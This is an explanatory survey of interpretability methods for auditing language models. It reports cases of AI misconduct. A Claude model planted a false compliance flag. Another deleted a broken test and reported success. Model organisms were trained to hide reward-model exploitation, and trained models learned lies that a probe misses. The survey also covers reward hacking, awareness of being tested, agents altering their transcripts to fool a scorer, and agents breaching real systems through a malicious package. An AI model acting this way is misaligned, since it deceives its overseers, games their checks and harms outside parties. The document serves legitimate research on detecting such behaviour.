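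It is unclear whether more training reduces false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's autoencoders improved, but when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction got better. Lek and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation. The increase was slower with an objective that rewards a readout for narrowing down the range of possible activations.

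An auditor often has to choose between two accounts that differ in one fact, such as whether a tool returned 491 or 492. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released autoencoder. The test used the autoencoder's reconstructor to rebuild the activation from each account, then picked the account whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one. It picked the original readout over readouts from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the original with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is about one and a half standard errors above chance (the standard error is 6.7 percentage points).

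The test treats the original readout as true. If the claim that Denamganaï altered was already a confabulation, the judge had to choose between two falsehoods, which would push the result towards 50%. Either way, recognising *which* activation a text describes is only weak evidence that each statement in the text is correct.

### A flag that claimed compliance

The readouts were more incriminating for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card describes an early version that was asked, during training, to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts, but used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it defined a variable, "No_macro_used=True", that served no purpose in the program.

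The readouts on this flag's tokens described it as a "compliance marker" for possible checkers and a trick to hide what the code was doing. Other readouts contained speculation about which files and restrictions a grader would inspect, though the model wrote nothing about grading.

This looks much more like strategic deception than the misreported sum does. The number 491 came from the model's own arithmetic, which is an innocent explanation, but a false label that no part of the program uses is hard to explain unless it is meant for a reader. Most of that argument rests on the flag itself, which anyone can see in the script. The readouts are the basis for the further claim that the model represented a grader and regarded the flag as a way to fool it. Without them, the model could simply have learned by trial and error that scripts with such labels score well.

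This claim has little independent support. Anthropic says it did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote. The best corroboration comes from a companion case, in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Readouts referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens. Sparse autoencoder features for knowingly breaking rules were also active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They trusted the readouts because the theme was so persistent, and they suspected that their sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature.

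Persistence is a reasonable ground for trusting a claim, but the evidence for this comes from claims about the text a model is reading, which researchers can check. The same may not be true of claims about what a model is thinking. In the companion case, the system prompt said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so frequent references to grading could partly reflect the prompt.

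Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run a causal test of a readout about rewards, in Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the readouts did. The researchers edited the readouts so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation h at one token of the prompt:

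Δ = ĥ(edited readout) − ĥ(original readout)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α controls the strength of the change. After the edit about rewards, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. An earlier edit of "rabbit" to "mouse" had changed the rhyme in the carrot verse about half the time, but that could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. The edit about rewards contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so its effect is better evidence that the readout captured something the model was using.

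However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through the public version of the model. The experiment also used a different model from the one that wrote the false flag. The result makes it plausible that readouts about graders can reflect a real influence on behaviour, but no one has tested whether they did so for the flag.

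### Measuring a suspicion the model doesn't mention

Awareness of a grader is closely related to awareness of being tested, which can make any safety test misleading. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and in one transcript it never questioned in its written reasoning whether the situation was real. Yet a readout of its internal state included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

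No one can directly check what the model believed, so such a readout can't be scored against correct labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the readouts changed accordingly.

The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript, partly because a readout can run to hundreds of tokens and takes a lot of compute to produce. A second language model then graded each readout for signs that the model being studied believed it was being tested. Descriptions of a task's format, such as a reference to exam questions, did not count. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

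A transcript counted as aware if any one of its 50 readouts did. This rule catches brief suspicions, but it also multiplies mistakes. If readouts wrongly mentioned a test at a rate p, and the errors were independent, the share of ordinary transcripts flagged would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With p at only 0.1%, this is already 4.9%.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using its coding tool, two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In conversations from the public Claude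 website, the rate was below 1%.

One would expect these differences if the readouts track suspicion. But tests and real conversations also differ in subject and style, and a verbalizer might have learned to associate certain kinds of text with benchmarks. The other two manipulations keep more of the situation the same.

In one test, the researchers recorded activations on prompts stating that the model was being tested and on matched prompts without that statement, and used the difference as a direction. Adding this direction to the model's activations during six evaluations made references to testing more frequent in the readouts, and subtracting it made them less frequent. This worked even on evaluations where the model's output never expressed suspicion. The test is slightly circular because the verbalizer reads the same activations the researchers altered. It shows that the readouts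 respond to a direction related to testing, but not that the direction amounts to a belief.

In the other manipulation, Claude rewrote the users' prompts for eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is the most natural of the three checks, since it changes what the model reads without directly editing its activations.

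Together, the results support using readouts to compare levels of suspicion between tests, but not reading the figures as probabilities. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test one time in five, and the true level can be higher than the measured one. On the blackmail test, the model's written output expressed suspicion in more transcripts than the readouts flagged, apparently because 50 random tokens often missed the short passage that expressed it.

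Linear probes can also measure this. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from real ones. The probes generalized to prompts from actual use, and they classified current deception evaluations as test-like. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected insider trading and sandbagging in the same model, so some of the deception used to test probes may come from a model that represents the situation as artificial.

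Readouts and probes don't always agree, however. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a probe for test awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with the readouts, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both methods flagged, such as one in which a user of a fictional darknet market asked the model to buy enriched uranium.

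To find out whether the suspicion changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed directions related to testing in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then misbehaved somewhat more in automated audits, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Its scores for deceiving users rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

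## One hidden objective, audited from representations and by tracing

Nobody could check Anthropic's diagnosis of the misreported tool result against the truth, because nobody knew what Claude Opus 4.6 had been aiming at. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had earlier avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret goal and challenging other researchers to find it. People and AI agents have since investigated this model with behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, and another team has traced its answers with attribution graphs.

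### How the model got its goal

RLHF usually trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting them instead of giving better answers. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their model to exploit such mistakes, a goal they called reward-model sycophancy.

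Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. First, the model read a large body of text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, ranging from a harmless preference for recipes that contain chocolate to a potentially harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding this also serves the hidden objective, because reward models are supposedly biased against answers that admit to flaws in RLHF. The work took several months, according to an interview in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

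The other five biases appeared in the documents but never affected the model's reward. One is a liking for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues report that as the model trained on the other biases, it wrote such verses more often and became more likely to follow new biases that researchers described in the prompt. According to one reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model followed new biases more when they concerned reward models than when they did not.

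A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would have had no reason to do any of this. The results fit a general strategy of doing whatever reward models supposedly like. They also fit a model that has learned to act like the kind of AI such reward models would produce, without seeking a high score. In both cases, the auditor's task is to find the single source of dozens of odd behaviours.

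Training on biased answers doesn't always produce a general goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with the same invented documents. Llama generalized worse to held-out biases when they fine-tuned it only on high-scoring answers than when they trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

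### Four teams that did not know the answer

In the auditing game, four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its goal. VentureBeat reports that three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. The three teams with more access found the goal, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as taking a team a few days.

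The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data. According to the same reader's notes, only two of the three winning teams could use sparse autoencoders. The third evidently found the goal without them, which also suggests that the data was important.

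The training data helped because an auditor who notices chocolate in strange places can search the data for the word. Semantic search also finds texts with a similar meaning that use other words. Either search could lead to the Oxford documents, which almost completely explain the behaviour.

Behavioural tests also produced evidence. The model had learned to keep its goal secret when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as someone else. Researchers therefore had it write the user's next message, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This was rare. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the original experiment found information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of such messages. The rate was 11.4% when the model instead continued a third-person text about the assistant's strange behaviour. If a share p of samples is revealing,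 the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of getting at least one is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives about 249 simulated user messages or 25 third-person texts. A program can produce these quickly, but someone still has to recognise the revealing one.

Sheshadri and colleagues took 100 samples with each method from the Llama replication after it had learned to resist interrogation, and both methods almost always failed. With a 1.2% success rate, simulated user messages would find nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so their failure could be chance. Third-person texts would almost never find nothing if they worked 11.4% of the time, so they did work less well on Llama.

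### What sparse autoencoders added

The two teams with sparse autoencoders could look for the goal in the model's activations. Auditors can see which features respond most to a sentence saying that the assistant may behave in concerning ways. They can suppress a feature and check whether an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a lasagne recipe, stops. They can also examine the features at the start of the assistant's turn, which may represent the character the model plays.

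Another objection in the notes is that if the autoencoder learned its features from data that included the Oxford documents, the texts used to label an active feature can lead an auditor straight to those documents. The autoencoder has then served as an indirect way to search for them. Experiments with AI auditors support this objection. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents play the same game. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on data without the documents.

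Even so, an active feature provides evidence that a search of the training data cannot. Training data describe many bad behaviours that a model never adopts, so finding a document about reward-model biases is weak evidence about the model's own behaviour. If a feature for those biases is active while the model answers an ordinary question, the auditor has a reason to connect the biases to that behaviour.

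In the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a publicly available autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They ranked its features by their activity at the start of the assistant's turn and read the top 20. One feature was active on the words where Llama exploited a bias, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the Oxford documents.

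But in the original Llama this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who saw that description might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised the pattern because they knew the list of biases, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found features that separate Llama's concealing answers from its confessions. Averaging activity over the whole conversation, instead of over the assistant's answer alone, removed the difference. Some of these features reflected language patterns that Llama had before it learned to conceal anything.

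### Auditing without the training data

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can run them with and without a tool and compare the results. Bricken and colleagues built an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Bricken and colleagues developed the agent on this same game, so it may do worse on other models.

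A real auditor may have no revealing documents to search for. Such documents could be extremely rare, or the model could have acquired its goal without any text that states it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, could expose the goal without such documents. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, both at a layer just before the middle of the model. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game.

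To win, an auditor had to show that the model knew its quirks were documented biases of reward models, which took more than listing the quirks. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations across the reply and found a readout that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

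Agents with this tool still failed in at least 85% of runs. The comparison with the sparse autoencoder is more encouraging, because the autoencoder also learned from generic text but didn't reliably help. Its features represented single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, rather than the idea that connects them. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of features, so a concept that is rare in its training data may not get one. A verbalizer can describe a rare concept by combining ordinary words.

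The verbalizer has another advantage, which complicates the result. It is a retrained copy of the model, so it already contains what the model learned from the Oxford documents. When it reads an activation about a chocolate recipe, it might supply the explanation from memory. An auditor would still learn something true about what the model knows, but not that the model was representing a reward-model bias at that moment. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. This suggests that the verbalizer does not rely on memory alone, because if it did, the later layer should have worked as well.

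This dependence on the layer also makes the audit less blind than it looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model biases. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would lack that hint. They could train autoencoders at several layers, but training each one takes a lot of compute.

Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could also search the data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The agents with all the data assumed that a hidden goal would come from the later stages and mostly searched there. Readouts from natural language autoencoders improved their results. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the readouts gave them no further benefit. The readouts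 did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found in any condition, but they helped agents see what the quirks had in common.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier 13%, because the agent and the grading were both different. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the resulting grades agreed with their own on 22 reports. They added a clause that credits evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rubric gave such evidence too little weight. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing.

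### Fourteen other behaviours

A tool that exposes one hidden goal may miss another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise, and writing programs that pass the known tests without solving the problem. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that describe it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

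The models had to be trained not to confess for the test to be realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before this training, the models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of prompts and the others on about 9%. The stronger of the two training methods, which penalises confessions as well as rewarding discreet answers, lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

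The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it had at most one additional tool. It made up to ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results across all 56 models, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
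| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. They work well because a second language model generates varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent often failed to use these tools properly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue raw text, it never did so.

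Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, a method that turns middle-layer activations into word predictions, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about an activation). These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the stronger training.

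The internal tools therefore helped least with the models that hid their behaviour best, where auditors most need help. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool, including prompting, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a planted scepticism about AI regulation, but other tools helped more. In the model that learned the scepticism from documents with the weaker training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about specific laws, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

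In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. For the model that writes programs to pass known tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for faked solutions. Steering towards honesty made the investigation worse, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead. Some of these failures are due more to the investigator than to the tool, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might avoid them.

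Earlier experiments with fine-tuned models found that planted behaviours can be unusually visible in a model's activations. If that was true in AuditBench, the internal tools had an advantage and still did worse than prompting. But AuditBench included neither natural language autoencoders nor attribution graphs, so it doesn't show whether tracing would have done better.

### Tracing the biased answers

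Lindsey and colleagues applied attribution graphs to the model trained on the Oxford documents. They first trained a new 10-million-feature transcoder for it on pretraining text that included the documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. One of the transcoder's features was active almost only on text that mentioned the Oxford study or the biases.

They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each once as a user's message in a dialogue and once as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues and in only one plain text, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. That exception makes sense because one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

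This count comes from reading representations and needs no graph. It suggests that training had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant's character. It can't show which answers the idea affects, because the feature is just as active when the model replies normally. The feature's label is also less reliable in dialogues than in documents, because the transcoder was trained on documents but no dialogues.

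To find out whether the features influenced the model's answers, Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for three biased answers. In the first, the model wrote a one-line poem and then began another verse with "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". In the graph for the word "And", the bias features received most of their input from features for dialogue and AI. The bias features and features for poetry together activated features for adding something to a text that seems finished, which promoted "And".

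In the second example, a user asked for the top law schools. The model listed five, then changed the subject, either telling the user to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number, if they saw a crime, or encouraging them to vote. The bias features were involved again, this time alongside features for law. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features and measured how often the model still showed these behaviors. The figures for the second answer come from 50 sampled continuations.

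| Behaviour | Did training reward it? | Normally | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| A reminder to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The drops confirm that the features matter in dialogues. They also explain how one goal can produce such different behaviour, including behaviour that never earned a reward. The bias features are always available, and the subject of the conversation determines which bias the model acts on.

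### The chocolate soup

In the third example, a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". The model had shown this bias during training, and the graph looked different from the earlier ones. The bias features promoted "chocolate" only weakly, partly through features for baking ingredients. Most of the support came from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, which promoted "chocolate" directly, without involving the bias features. The model seems to have learned to mention chocolate whenever the subject is food.

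When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the bias features to negative values, however, the answer changed to "vegetables". An invented example shows how this result and the graph can both be right. Suppose the habit adds 6 to the score for "chocolate", the goal adds 2, and "vegetables" scores 5.

| Bias features | Score for "chocolate" | Score for "vegetables" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 | Chocolate |
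| Removed | 6 | 5 | Chocolate |
| Reversed | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 | Vegetables |

The answer changes when the goal is reversed, but not when it is removed. The experiment on the real model therefore shows that the bias features can influence the answer, but not that the model needs them to say "chocolate". If Lindsey and colleagues also used negative values for the poem and the law schools, as they did for the cosine, those drops may overstate how much the behaviours normally depend on the goal. Setting the features to exactly zero would show how much each behaviour depends on them.

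The difference between a habit and a goal would matter to an engineer. If training removed the goal, the model might still recommend chocolate soup out of habit, and someone might wrongly conclude that the goal had survived. Training the model to stop mentioning chocolate could remove the habit but leave the goal, which could still affect the model's behavior in dozens of other ways.

### What the tracers already knew

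The readings and the graphs support each other on the central point. The natural language autoencoder mentioned reward-model biases most often at the start of the assistant's turn, and the transcoder's bias features received their input from the dialogue format. The two methods work very differently, but they are not fully independent because the tracing study determined which layer the autoencoder was trained on.

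A simpler experiment could have shown much of what the graphs showed about which behaviours depend on the goal. Once researchers have a feature for the goal, they can suppress it during many kinds of conversation and record which behaviours fade. This would have misled them about the soup answer, which changed under suppression just as the other behaviours did. Only the graph showed that a stronger route to that answer ran through ordinary cooking concepts.

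But the blind teams had to discover the goal, while Lindsey and colleagues knew it from the start and used their graphs to explain it. Because of this, they knew to include the Oxford documents in the transcoder's training data, could tell which of the model's remarks were symptoms, and could recognise a feature for reward-model biases. None of the blind teams or auditing agents described above had attribution graphs, so tracing has no success rate to compare with the 12% to 15% for readouts.

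Someone tracing the model's computations without knowing its hidden objective would have some chance of finding it. If they wondered why an answer about law schools ended with a remark about the emergency services, they could draw a graph for that remark, and the bias features would appear in it. But they might not be able to tell what those features represented. The features' clearest label came from the Oxford documents, and sparse autoencoders trained without those documents failed to produce a clear feature for the goal.

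Lindsey and colleagues propose a way to search without knowing the goal, which is to look for features tied to dialogue in general, since these may reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics. An auditor could present the same questions with and without the dialogue format and list the features active only in dialogues. In a normal model, that list would presumably include features for politeness, being an AI and answering questions. The auditor would have to notice that a feature about reward-model biases did not belong there.

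## Detectors in training, live monitoring and incident investigations

The teams that audited the model with the hidden objective did so after its training had ended, so it could not adapt to their tools. A developer could also use a detector during training to reward honest answers and penalise deceptive ones, but the model might learn to evade the detector and continue deceiving.

### Training with a lie detector

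Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when each outcome occurs. They imagine a company with two kinds of reviewers. Cheap reviewers prefer a deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the deception. Expensive reviewers recognise deception and prefer the truth, but the company can afford few of them. It therefore pays them to label a small sample of answers, trains a probe on those labels, and sends them every answer the probe flags.

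For the experiment, they built DolusChat, a dataset that Moustafa and colleagues later used to train probes. It contains roughly 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI system whether anything unusual has happened recently. The system's notes record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. One answer admits this and the other denies it, so anyone with the notes can tell which is false.

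The probe is a logistic regression on the middle-layer activation at the answer's last token. Simulated reviewers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and chose between the two answers with

P(reviewer prefers the lie) = e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, although the paper reports 5%.

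Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices with two algorithms. DPO (direct preference optimization) makes the model favour the preferred answer in each existing pair. GRPO has the model write several new answers to each question and reinforces those that a reward model scores highest, so the model can try out different lies and learn which ones succeed. GRPO maximises

reward − β · D

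where D measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how strongly training holds the model back. These are the shares of deceptive answers that three of the trained models gave to the same 100 questions.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
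| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85% of the trained model's answers once the probe caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

The GRPO models did more than lie at random and hope to escape notice. If the probe catches a share c of lies, a model that ignores the probe earns an average of

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

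for lying and 1 for telling the truth, so lying pays only when c is below one third. The models lied even when the probe caught more than half of the lies in the dataset, which suggests that they had found lies it tended to miss. Almost all the answers of the model in the table's second row did score below the probe's threshold.

A stronger pull towards the reference model, set by β, could prevent this. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, raising β reduced deception towards zero, while a β below 0.05 produced around 90% undetected lies. β mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of them.

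The share of lies the probe catches depends on how many false alarms the company accepts. The probe caught about 91% of lies when it flagged 1% of truthful answers, but only about 68% when it flagged 0.1%. If a company raised the threshold to save its reviewers' time, a procedure that would have produced honest models could instead produce models that lie without being detected.

Meeting the safe condition would be harder outside this experiment, because the probe was trained on the same kinds of lies it had to catch, and detectors often do badly on new kinds. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter on other datasets, though not necessarily at the same thresholds. They are also unsure about larger models, because probes work better on them but a stronger reward model needs fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, and developers now train reasoning models with ever smaller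 values of β.

The probe read the original model's activations even when it scored answers from a trained model. A trained model could therefore evade the probe only by changing what it wrote. The experiment did not test a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained, which could also change.

Many of the GRPO model's lies scored below the threshold but still well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

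### Would a trace be harder to evade?

These results concern a probe, and there are reasons to expect a trace to hold up better. A probe measures one direction, and training can change the score along that direction without changing what the model does. Suppose a model encodes a fact as (3, 0), and a later layer uses the sum of the two entries. If training shifts the encoding to (0, 3), the later layer still receives 3, but the score of a probe with weights (1, 0) falls from 3 to 0. A trace works back from the output to whatever contributed to it, so an ideal trace would find the fact in its new place. It would miss the fact only if the model stopped using it.

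Real traces are incomplete. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a substantial part of the MLPs' output unexplained. If it had no feature for the new encoding, the fact would be hidden in an error node. Further training also changes the model but not the transcoder, so the features and their labels become less reliable unless researchers retrain the transcoder.

A mechanism can also be spread over many components. For example, a single feature that adds 5 to the score for a false answer would stand out in the graph. If 100 features each added 0.05 instead, the total effect would be the same, but a graph that keeps only the most influential nodes might leave them all out. Suppressing any one of them would barely change the answer, and a researcher would have to recognise that all 100 are part of the same mechanism before suppressing them together.

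Even a complete trace needs someone to interpret it. The graph for Claude Opus 4.6's misreported tool result, for example, would probably have looked similar if the model had been lying. If a model learned to deceive through computations that look ordinary, a person could read an accurate graph and still miss the deception.

Most training has so far not used tracing, because a researcher can spend over an hour on a single graph. Shen and colleagues' detector automatically turns small graphs into a score, which a developer could use as a training signal. But training would then favour anything that lowered the score, just as it does with a probe. A developer would learn more by keeping tracing out of training and using it on a sample of the answers that the probe had passed.

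### Probes on live traffic

Monitoring a finished model avoids this pressure as long as nobody uses the alarms to train the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes two systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which probes screen all traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use every layer and check both requests and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepMind's probes use a single middle layer and check requests for help with cyberattacks. Both systems are meant to detect misuse by users, not deception by the model.

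Monitoring for reward hacking comes closer to that task. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for this behaviour. Goodfire sells tools for studying and monitoring models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Its researchers found a direction for reward hacking from the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To learn what the direction stands for, they looked for internet texts that scored highly on it. One described computer chips that manufacturers had designed to do well on a speed test rather than in ordinary use. Another described a mapping program that hid information in its images to use later. The direction therefore seems to stand for a broader idea than bad code. But a high score doesn't by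 itself prove that the model is cheating, because these texts only describe cheating. The deception probe on Llama similarly fired on honest confessions.

Goodfire reports that the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning. It also considers the probes cheap enough to monitor whole training runs live, whereas having a second language model judge every output would be slow and too expensive.

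False alarms matter less here because the behaviour is so common. In tests of three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max), Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The examples include copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests, so many of these cases are much milder than stealing an answer key. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, the share of correct alarms for a probe with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate is

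(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

Goodfire proposes using the probe's alarms to pause a run and stop a hack in progress, and to find and repair tasks that are impossible or badly built. Repairing a task removes the reason to cheat. If developers only discarded the attempts that the probe flagged, training would still reward cheating that the probe missed, the same incentive that produced undetected lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

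### Investigating an attack from the transcripts

After an incident, investigators have to explain what a model did, often without evidence from its internal states. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examined the evidence available to two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".

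The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might still have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor was not running at the time but would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

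Anthropic examined its models' internals when it assessed four incidents of its own in September 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a secret. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded from such statements that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September,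 it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

### What did Mythos 5 believe?

Anthropic mainly used two tools, a natural language autoencoder and the template lens, to look for beliefs that the model did not state. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps".

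| What Anthropic looked for in Mythos 5 | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" while the model called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| Readouts that said "this is real" at actions where the model called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| Stable signs of rationalisation in answers that called the model's actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

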